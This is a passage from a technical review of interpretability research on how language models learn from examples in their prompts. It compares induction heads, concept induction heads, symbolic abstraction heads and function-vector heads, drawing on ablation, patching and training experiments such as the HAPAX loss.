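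Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, show that strong induction scores do not guarantee that a model depends on induction. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without extra snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice. The snippets increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on tasks taken from Todd and colleagues. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still hurt few-shot performance more than random removal, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained without snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets produced more redundant induction heads, so each one mattered less. They did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so Yin and Steinhardt's explanation could also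 apply to these losses.

Group ablations can also understate the importance of individual heads, including function-vector heads. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates candidate heads that support the right answer from heads that work against it. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy in all six settings tested. If an experimenter removes both kinds together, their effects partly cancel.

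### Grown and looped models

The balance between the two kinds of head varies between transformers. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a grown model and a looped model, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The grown model started with four layers and reached 36 through repeated duplication of a four-layer block, with each copy then free to change independently. The looped model ran a block of eight layers twice between two sets of ten ordinary layers, so it also had 36 steps but only 28 distinct layers.

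Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion method gave the same ordering of the two kinds of head in all three models. When larger fractions of the heads were removed, however, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, on both few-shot performance and token-loss difference. These models rely more on induction even when the top function-vector heads are left intact.

Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads came from duplicating two heads that already showed strong induction when the model had only four layers. The grown model also made better use of examples on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored about 7 percentage points above the ordinary model when given eight. This doesn't show that induction caused the improvement, because growing a model also changes much else.

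Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, the contribution of induction heads to few-shot learning depends partly on how a model acquired its layers, and the near-zero contribution in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models doesn't hold for all transformers of that size.

### An experiment to separate copying from task encoding

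A better test would separate the two functions within a head, instead of sparing or removing the whole head. The averages that define function vectors offer a way to do this. An experimenter could replace a shared head's output with its average over other prompts for the same task. This keeps what the head contributes about the task in general but removes what it copied for this particular question. The experimenter could then repeat the test with an average over many different tasks, which removes both.

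If the shared heads matter because they encode the task, the same-task average should do little harm and the mixed average should do a lot, and sparing the heads would be justified. If they matter because they find and copy the right label, the same-task average should already do most of the damage, and sparing them would be misleading.

The experiment would have to test the same models on "Foo" and "Bar" tasks and on tasks whose answers are absent from the prompt. Llama-3-8B would be an obvious choice, because Crosbie and Shutova found such large losses in that model. Each ablation would also need a check on repeated random tokens to confirm that it had disabled copying.

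This test would not detect an indirect contribution from induction heads. They tend to be in slightly earlier layers than function-vector heads, so they could help those heads form their output without affecting the answer directly. Researchers can test for this with path patching, which changes the signal one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used path patching on a task in which every sum is off by one. Given examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model should answer "3+3=" with 7. In Gemma-2 (9B), an open model from Google, they found earlier heads that attend from each example's answer to the equals sign before it, and later heads that attend from the final equals sign back to those answers. This wiring resembles the copying circuit, but the later heads write "add one" instead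 of a token from the prompt. With 16 examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six of these later heads with their output on correct sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

These heads combine the attention pattern of induction with the output of a function vector. They also differ from the heads Todd and colleagues found. In Llama 2 (7B), Ye and colleagues found the corresponding heads in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues' were all before layer 20. Even a perfect test of which group matters more could therefore miss some of the heads that carry a task across from the examples, because they may not rank highly on either score.

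## Induction over meanings and abstract roles

The off-by-one heads in Gemma-2 write something that isn't in the prompt, so it's unclear whether they count as induction heads. The copying circuit might handle abstract tasks by working on richer inputs, such as word meanings instead of tokens, or these tasks might need a different mechanism that only looks similar. The question became more concrete in 2025, when researchers found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word and heads that predict which abstract role comes next.

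### Heads that copy whole words

A model may split the bird name "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". An induction head can copy the word one token at a time, but this doesn't help much with translation, because the word in another language splits into different tokens.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a multi-token word as a unit. They call these concept induction heads and the ordinary kind token induction heads. The idea of two routes comes from the psychology of reading, where one route converts letters into sounds and the other goes straight from a written word to its meaning. In 1966, Marshall and Newcombe described a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The patient could still access the meanings of words but not their letters.

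A head that copies all of "waxwing" will also make "w" more likely, as a token induction head does. To tell the two kinds of head apart, Feucht and colleagues measured a head's effect on the "next-next" token. Their prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed only by "w". The model can predict "ax" from the first half. In a corrupted version, the first half has different tokens, so the model can't predict "ax" from it.

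The researchers took one head's output at the second "bar" in the clean run and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted run. They then measured how much the probability of "ax" increased one position later, at "w". Averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 multi-token names and terms, this gives

$$\text{concept-copying score}_h = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}) \Big)$$

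where $c_2$ is the word's second token. Since "w" is already in the corrupted prompt, a head that only promotes "w" scores nothing. To raise the probability of "ax", it has to leave information about the rest of the word at "bar", where later layers can pick it up. For token induction heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the very next one.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring heads simply copy the next few tokens, whatever they are. They measured the effect on the next-next token when both tokens were random. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third as large as with real words.

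The scores are tiny. The top head in Llama-2-7B scored 0.0011, meaning it raised the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point, and no other head scored nearly as high. Such scores can rank heads, but showing that the heads matter requires removing them in groups.

The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window" and concept induction heads attend to "ane". Positions can't read from later ones, so the model can't have put the whole word together before its last token. The separation isn't perfect. In Llama-2-7B, concept-copying scores correlated at 0.44 with attention to the ends of words, and a few heads attended to both places.

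A previous-token head alone wouldn't produce this attention pattern. It would record at "ane", the last token of "windowpane", that the preceding token was "p", which wouldn't match a query from the token before "windowpane". Some other component must therefore carry information about what came before the word to its last token. Feucht and colleagues identify the heads that do the copying but not the ones that prepare their keys, so half of this circuit remains unexplained.

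### Removing one route at a time

The researchers tested four open models of similar size: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt had a numbered list of ten words and then a second list with, for example, their English translations. The model had to supply the tenth item of the second list. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or plain copies, either of English words or of nonsense made from random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had these effects:

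| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying nonsense | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Removing concept induction heads impaired translation, while removing token induction heads broke nonsense copying and spared translation. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. General damage can't explain both results. If translation had suffered only because it is a harder task, removing token induction heads would have disrupted it too. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either type of head can copy them.

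With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Given a literary sentence about rereading one's comments on a poet, it kept "opalescent light" and "fiery orb" but changed the word order and dropped a phrase. Llama-3-8B turned a short Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression.

These examples are striking, but Feucht and colleagues chose to ablate 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Llama-2-7B's rewrite of the Python loop didn't do the same thing as the original. When the text was a list of English words, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of them after the same ablation.

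The other models' results on the list tasks are also less clear-cut. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept induction heads damaged nonsense copying too. In Pythia-6.9B, contrary to the dual-route account, removing token induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two kinds of head may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other three models were trained on at least 2 trillion. That is plausible, but the four models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show whether the amount of training data is the cause.

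When the researchers used only words that are a single token in Llama-2-7B, the two ablations still had different effects, but the difference was smaller. For such words, copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same operation.

### Which word and which language

If concept induction heads carry meanings, their output should work in any language. To test this, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one prompt that translated a word such as "child" from Spanish into Italian, and another that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They inserted the outputs of the top concept induction heads from the first prompt into the second. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had determined the word's meaning but not its language. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads.

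Function-vector heads did the opposite. When the researchers inserted these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. This worked only for some languages. Inserting outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one didn't make the model answer in Italian.

Translation therefore seems to need both kinds of head, one for the content and one for the task. The same may be true of antonyms, since removing function-vector heads also damaged the antonym lists. This complicates the debate over whether induction heads or function-vector heads are responsible for in-context behaviour, because a model can depend on both for a single answer.

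The ablations are also hard to interpret because, in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score, by a large margin. Removing concept induction heads in order of their scores therefore removes the strongest function-vector head first, so some of the damage to translation could come from losing information about the task rather than the word. Yin and Steinhardt raised the same problem about ordinary induction heads. The patching results reduce this concern because they show that the top concept induction heads, as a group, can change the word without changing the language.

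The lookup in these list tasks may be quite simple. Both lists are numbered, so the "10." at the end of the prompt exactly matches the "10." before the French word. All the abstraction could be in what the head copies. Olsson and colleagues' category-matching head instead made an abstract match and copied a literal label. Their translation head, which had a low copying score, looks more like a concept induction head.

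### An abstract rule over arbitrary tokens

Copying a meaning still means copying something that a word in the prompt already has. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the meanings of the tokens are no help. A typical prompt contains two complete examples and an unfinished one:

- iac, ilege, iac
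- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The pattern is ABA, where the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". In other prompts the pattern is ABB, and the third item repeats the second. The tokens are random, and no two examples share any. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right when given two examples. Cognitive scientists have used the same kind of task to argue that humans, including seven-month-old infants, can process abstract rules.

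The minimal copying circuit gets this wrong. In the actual prompts, a caret separates the items, so the last token is a caret. The earlier carets came before "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", never before "ks". Looking for the most similar earlier example doesn't help either, because "iac" and "ptest" completed those examples. The answer appears in the prompt, but the model has to work out which of two new tokens to copy.

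Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

| Heads | Layers | Where they act | What they attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | Third item of each example | The matching item in the same example | Its role, A |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | End of the prompt | Third items of the examples | A prediction that A comes next |
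| Retrieval heads | Late | End of the prompt | "ks", which has role A | The token "ks" |

In the first stage, a symbol abstraction head at the second "iac" matches this token to the first item. It then reads mainly the first item's position in the example, not its identity, so it writes something like "same as the first item", which is what role A means. At "ptest" it writes the same thing, although the token is different. In an ABB example, it would attend to the second item and write role B.

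Once the symbolic induction heads have predicted role A, the retrieval heads use it as a pointer to find the A item of the unfinished example and copy the token there. For this to work, the model must already have marked "ks" as A and "ixe" as B. Yang and colleagues assume that it does this in a way that earlier research on language models described, but they don't test this.

### Separating a role from the token that fills it

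A head that responds to "iac" as the A item might just be responding to "iac". To rule this out, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same tokens have different roles:

- ABA: "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest", "ks ixe …"
- ABB: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks …"

The third items in both prompts are "iac" and "ptest", and the right answer to both is "ks". Suppose an experimenter inserts a head's output from the ABB prompt into the run on the ABA prompt. If the head carries the identity of a token, nothing should change. If it carries a role, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and shift towards "ixe". Because "ixe" isn't the right answer to either prompt, this shift is unlikely to happen by accident.

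They measured the shift with logits. If $z$ stands for the logits before patching and $z^*$ for the logits after, the score is

$$s = \left(z^*_{\text{ixe}} - z^*_{\text{ks}}\right) - \left(z_{\text{ixe}} - z_{\text{ks}}\right)$$

If "ks" was ahead by 4 before patching and by 3.5 after (made-up numbers), the score is $-3.5 - (-4) = 0.5$. To find retrieval heads, the researchers used pairs that keep the rule and swap the two tokens of the unfinished example, so the token to copy changes but its role stays the same.

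The locations of the effects matched the proposal. Changing roles had an effect first in early layers, at the third item of each example, and then in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. Changing tokens had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. A fairly small number of heads accounted for each effect.

Yang and colleagues then removed the heads of each type, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As controls, they removed either the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers or heads chosen at random. In both cases they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same drop. The random control is more informative, since the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter for the task.

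These controls show that the task depends on particular heads, but they don't show that those heads are specific to abstract tasks. Removing them might also break the copying of random strings, and removing ordinary induction heads might break the ABA task. Feucht and colleagues ran ablations in both directions. Yang and colleagues could have done the same by removing each set of heads and testing the model on both tasks, but they compared the heads' scores instead.

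They also looked for the three stages in 12 other models. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. That fits the idea that the task needs these heads, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

### Two correlations

Across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with prefix-matching scores but 0.86 with function-vector scores. The figures were 0.13 and 0.82 in the first version of the paper, which used the older Llama3-70B. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads are separate from standard induction heads and essentially the same as function-vector heads.

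The high correlation is not very surprising, because both scores measure how a head's output at the end of the prompt affects the answer to the same kind of problem. Function-vector scores depend on the task used to calculate them, and here the task was again ABA and ABB. The correlation is good evidence that, on this task, the same heads carry the function vector and the predicted role, but it isn't evidence that the heads behind "Cairo" work by predicting roles.

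The low correlation is between two less similar measures. A prefix-matching score measures only attention, while a symbolic induction score measures the effect of a head's output, on a different kind of prompt. These differences could explain some of the gap between 0.11 and 0.86. The model also has 5,120 heads, most of which probably do very little on either test, so a few heads could still do both prefix matching and symbolic induction despite the weak correlation.

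Yang and colleagues suggest that a function vector arises when symbol abstraction heads compute the relation within each example and symbolic induction heads then combine the results. When they calculated function-vector scores at the third item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, the scores correlated at 0.47 with symbol abstraction scores and at only 0.06 with symbolic induction scores.

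### How abstract the symbols are

The heads' outputs are not quite true symbols, which would be the same whatever token they stood for. Yang and colleagues compared outputs across prompts and found that they were more alike when they shared a role, but also somewhat more alike when they shared a token. For symbol abstraction heads, the pattern of similarities correlated at 0.56 with the pattern expected from roles and at 0.24 with the one expected from tokens. For symbolic induction heads, the figures were 0.69 and 0.03, so most of the leakage of token information seems to happen in the first stage.

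Part of the output is much more abstract than the whole. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell A from B using one set of tokens, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right about 98% of the time for both kinds of head. This shows that the output distinguishes A from B in a form that doesn't depend on the tokens, but not that later layers ignore the rest of the output. In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the model more likely implements the three stages approximately than exactly. They leave the question open in the current version.

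They suggest this leakage may contribute to "content effects", where a model reasons better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same. People show these effects too. The roles were also clearer when the model answered correctly than when it made a mistake, as we would expect if the answer depends on them.

The classifier test changed the tokens but kept the layout of the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* tests changes of layout in the same Llama-3.1 70B model. The researchers extracted function vectors for antonyms from three kinds of prompt and added each vector to a new prompt that ended with "salty". The vector from English word pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French word pairs mostly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised that of an opening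 bracket by 53 points. These vectors evidently contain the format of the prompt as well as the relation.

Vectors built from a different set of heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, regardless of which format they came from. So the model has a more abstract representation of "opposite", but mostly in heads that have less effect on few-shot answers. If symbolic induction heads are function-vector heads, as Yang and colleagues believe, their outputs may generalise across tokens but little else.

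The type of relation also matters. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found stable representations of "antonym" and "category" but none of "previous" or "next". Yang and colleagues did find their three stages in alphabet puzzles that depend on "previous" and "next", such as changing "i j k" to "i j l". The findings are compatible because a head can be essential to a relation in one format without representing it the same way in others.

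Yang and colleagues' results for word analogies are harder to reconcile with a general symbol processor. They found the same three stages, but the symbolic induction scores for antonyms and synonyms had a correlation of −0.63. Heads that helped with one relation tended to do little for the other or to work against it. For ABA and ABB, the correlation was 0.54. The researchers interpret this as specialisation within a shared strategy. The results also fit the weaker claim that each head encodes a few particular tasks.

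### What counts as the same mechanism

The copying circuit doesn't explain these abstract tasks if two behaviours must use the same heads to have the same mechanism. In Llama-2-7B, ablation separates token induction heads from concept induction heads, and symbolic induction heads mostly have low prefix-matching scores. But a mechanism can also be a rule that different heads apply to different contents. In that sense, two behaviours have the same mechanism if their heads do the same thing with the information they receive.

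In Olsson and colleagues' sense, an induction head predicts that whatever followed a similar context earlier in the prompt will come next now. A looser definition, in which a head finds relevant earlier text and copies it forward, is too broad to be interesting because it fits nearly every attention head.

Concept induction heads fit this definition well, with a word in place of a token. Of the three stages in the ABA task, only the middle one fits. The symbol abstraction heads in the first stage compare items within a single example and don't predict anything. The retrieval heads in the last stage fetch "ks" because it has the right role, not because it followed something similar.

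The middle step could work in at least two ways. In a direct translation of the copying circuit, the head would match on the previous role. If the last item was a B, and earlier an A came after a B, it would predict an A. Alternatively, the head could match on position within the example, predicting an A for the third slot because the third slot held an A earlier. We can't distinguish these methods using ABA and ABB patterns, because the third item always comes after a B.

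Yang and colleagues used the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC to test whether the heads match on the previous role or on position. The fourth item of AABA and the third item of ABCB both come after a B. The heads' keys at these two places should be similar if they match on the previous role, and different if they match on position. Position fitted better, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.29 for the keys and 0.63 against 0.33 for the queries.

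Some heads in GPT-2 seem to find matches by position, which departs from the two-head circuit but perhaps not from induction. Researchers define induction heads by their behaviour, so by that definition these heads also count, and matching on position is another way of implementing the induction rule.

The plain copying rule already works for any A and any B, so the word "symbolic" doesn't mark a sharp boundary either. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), describe ordinary induction heads as largely independent of content. The ABA task also requires recognising that "iac" and "ptest" have something in common that neither token contains.

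That ability may not require a complex model. Al-Saeedi and Härmä, in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), found that a model with only two layers can learn an abstract template and continue it. Models can also do this in more than one way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb trained models from scratch that developed symbol abstraction heads but then applied the rule by a rotation instead of using the other two kinds of head.

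The definition of an induction head affects how to read the ablation studies. Prefix-matching scores pick out heads that match exact tokens, so an experimenter who removes "the induction heads" by this score may leave concept and symbolic induction heads in place. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads would be compatible with a broad version of the induction hypothesis if those heads carry out induction over roles. So far, the evidence that they do comes mostly from ABA and ABB patterns. Feucht and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads as function-vector heads under another name.

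Large models probably use induction over several kinds of content, in largely separate heads, and rarely use it alone. In the alphabet puzzles, for example, MLP layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads had acted. Yang and colleagues infer that the model first retrieves a letter and then changes it into the next or previous one. Only the retrieval step resembles copying.

### The "stochastic parrot" dispute

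Yang and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. They call their results "strikingly at odds" with the description of language models as stochastic parrots and the related idea that they are engines of approximate retrieval. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they meant that a language model joins linguistic forms based on probabilistic patterns, without reference to meaning.

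That description makes one claim about patterns and another about meaning, and the ABA results mainly concern the first. A model that could only reproduce word sequences common in its training data should be no more likely to produce "ks" than "ixe". The paired prompts go further by showing that changing an internal representation of the rule changes the answer. This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the parrot view.

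The three-stage mechanism is weak evidence about meaning, because the tokens in the task don't mean anything. Someone could accept the mechanism in full and still hold that the model manipulates symbols without understanding them. John Searle made this point about computers in 1980 with his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Concept induction heads are more relevant, since their outputs stand for the same word in several languages. But a critic who thinks meaning requires contact with the world outside language would say that these heads only relate some words to others.

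The description "approximate retrieval" is harder to argue against, because all three stages consist of attention heads looking something up, and Yang and colleagues named the last kind retrieval heads. Their results are evidence against retrieval of memorised answers from training, but not against a model solving the problem through several lookups in its own prompt.

Defenders of the parrot description don't seem to have answered Yang and colleagues directly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* comes closest, with evidence that the representations driving few-shot answers depend on format. This challenges how abstract the representations are, but not whether they are structured. Griffiths and colleagues interpret such circuits as a form of symbol processing, but their support isn't independent, because Taylor Webb co-wrote both their paper and Yang and colleagues'.

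A behavioural study from September 2026, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, reaches a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. Its tasks resemble small invented languages in which following an instruction's meaning conflicts with familiar word patterns. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of them. The researchers conclude that abstraction based on meaning explains this better than superficial statistics do, but say they are not claiming that the models understand language as people do.

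## Whether abstract abilities depend on learning to copy first

A model may need to learn plain copying before it can form the heads for abstract tasks, even if it makes little use of copying on those tasks once trained. Ablations of trained models, such as those by Yin and Steinhardt and by Kapl and colleagues, can't test this.

Some abilities in language models do depend on others learned first. Barez and colleagues describe a case in models trained to fill in missing words, where attention heads that follow a sentence's grammatical structure appear shortly before the model improves on grammar tests. Suppressing those heads during training delays the improvement. Induction heads could play a similar role for few-shot learning.

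### Heads that start out copying

The best evidence for this view comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who tracked individual heads at eight points in the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, and kept improving.

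Many strong function-vector heads began as induction heads. Early in training, they scored about as high on induction as the heads that specialised in it. Later, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

A conversion like this would be easy to explain because, in a few-shot prompt, both kinds of head read mainly from the answers in the examples. An induction head could therefore become a function-vector head mostly by changing its output from the answers themselves to something they have in common.

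Feucht and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, where some of the top concept induction heads were good at copying random tokens before they started copying whole words. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

The change from induction heads to function-vector heads, without the reverse, is weaker evidence than it seems. A head can't make the reverse change until function-vector heads exist, and by then most induction heads had been in place for a long time. The early copying stage might also have little to do with abstraction. Ordinary text is so repetitive that copying is useful early in training, and many heads that can read from useful positions may copy for a while, whatever they do later.

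### Two explanations for the change

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. They suggest that induction heads help the model begin to learn few-shot tasks, and that the more effective function-vector heads gradually replace them. This fits the order in which the two kinds of head appear during training, and the small effect of removing pure induction heads from large trained models. But some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so at least those heads didn't need to be induction heads first.

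The other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head would then keep doing induction, and its induction score would fall only because its attention has to serve several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is surprising if induction is essential to what they do.

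That objection isn't conclusive, because a function-vector head with a low induction score might still be doing approximate matching, which the score can miss. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

### A training loss that ignores copyable tokens

Şahin and colleagues ran a similar test. Their training method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The model still receives ordinary text, including repetitions, but the loss excludes every token that the copying rule could have predicted.

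A position $j$ is left out if the same pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \ \text{for some}\ 1 < i < j \,\}$$

The HAPAX loss is the average of the usual loss $L_t$ over the set $U$ of positions that still count:

$$L_{\text{HAPAX}} = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{t \in U} L_t$$

In "cat sat mat cat sat", the second "sat" doesn't count because "cat sat" has occurred before. The second "cat" counts even though it repeats a token, because "mat cat" is a new pair, so looking up what followed "mat" would not have helped predict it.

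HAPAX trains the model not to copy, rather than only removing the reward for copying. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the context, so any prediction the copying rule makes there is wrong.

Şahin and colleagues had tried more direct methods. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual one. When they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. The models still learned to copy as long as copying helped them predict the training data.

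The main experiment compared two models with 1 billion parameters, both trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained with the ordinary loss and the other with HAPAX, which left 31.7% of the tokens out of the loss.

### What happened to copying

By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated random sequence. It also did much worse on most extractive tasks. For example, it picked out the first of three listed items 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

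In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point, after a sudden rise early in training. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and it took about 1,800 steps to emerge. Several of the remaining heads attended to the right token but didn't copy it. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

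Ignoring almost a third of the tokens also means less training signal, which could have weakened copying by itself. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of positions in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the three models compared as follows:

| Training loss | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
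| Random positions ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Ignoring random positions made almost no difference, so the drop in copying comes from which tokens HAPAX ignores. But the control run stopped at 5,000 steps, so it can't show how much the missing signal affected abstractive tasks by the end of training.

### Abstractive tasks and the target answer

If abstract abilities depended on strong copying, the HAPAX model should have been much worse at abstractive tasks, or at least slower to learn them. Şahin and colleagues tested it and an ordinary model on 34 such tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%.

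That comparison has a flaw, because on tasks with few possible answers a model can score well by copying from the examples. For instance, one task asks which instrument a musician plays, and its data contain only four instruments. The researchers therefore ran a second, target-excluded evaluation, in which none of the examples had the same answer as the test question. The ordinary model then fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model rose to 22.1%:

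| Type of task | Ordinary, standard prompts | HAPAX, standard prompts | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-level rules, such as capitalising (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge, such as capitals (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
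| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With the target excluded, the HAPAX model and the ordinary model had a statistically significant difference in performance on 28 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of them. Part of the ordinary model's score on standard prompts therefore seems to come from copying answers.

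But the HAPAX model's lead doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at abstraction, because its training gives it an advantage in this evaluation. In a few-shot prompt, the same marker, such as a colon, usually comes before every answer. HAPAX trains a model not to predict a token that has already followed that marker. The evaluation excludes the target from the earlier examples, so the right answer is always a token that hasn't yet followed the marker.

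Sentiment classification has only two labels, so when the target is "negative", every example in the target-excluded prompt is labelled "positive". The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% on standard prompts to 2.7% on these, as expected of a model that copies labels, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. In a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 28.8% on standard prompts and 86.7% with the target excluded. A model that judged the sentiment of each sentence should score about the same in both settings, so much of that 86.7% probably comes from avoiding the label in the examples.

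The most informative tasks are those where nearly every question has its own answer, so excluding the target barely matters. The HAPAX model put 78.2% of verbs into the past tense correctly, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and formed 76.6% of plurals correctly, against 63.9%. It also named 42.3% of capitals correctly on standard prompts, against 29.6%. It may gain a little here too by not repeating an earlier wrong answer, but a model can't get these right just by avoiding repetition. These results are good evidence that the model kept its abstractive abilities despite losing most of its ability to copy.

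Both models also did better on most tasks with five examples than with one. This suggests that they were using the prompt and not only recalling, say, that "Cairo" often appears near "Egypt".

The abilities didn't develop late either. With the target excluded, both models started to improve at similar points in training. In two other pairs of runs, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then improved together.

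### Token-loss difference without the copyable tokens

Judged by token-loss difference alone, however, the HAPAX models never became able to learn from context. In the ordinary models from those further runs, the difference rose to a peak of 0.45 by step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it was close to zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative, which means they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

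Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared, and the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. The HAPAX model also had lower loss at both positions. So the jump that drew attention to induction heads in 2022 seems to reflect the model learning to copy, and provides little evidence about when abstractive abilities begin.

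### Adding practice at copying

The opposite experiment gives a model more practice at copying. If copying is a stepping stone, extra practice early on might improve few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz tested this with their repeated snippets of random tokens. At the start of training, a snippet had a 50% chance of preceding each piece of ordinary text, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps on the same number of tokens, so the snippets replaced some ordinary text.

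Training with snippets didn't help much. At 1 billion parameters, the average score on 14 standard benchmarks was 24.2% without snippets and 24.3% with the best of three snippet designs. The models trained with snippets were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 14.9 instead of 14.1.

This is only weak evidence against the stepping-stone view. Ordinary text already contains a lot of repetition, which may have been enough for the models to learn to copy, in which case adding more would not help. Sabry and Belz also analysed only the finished models, so they would have missed a temporary head start.

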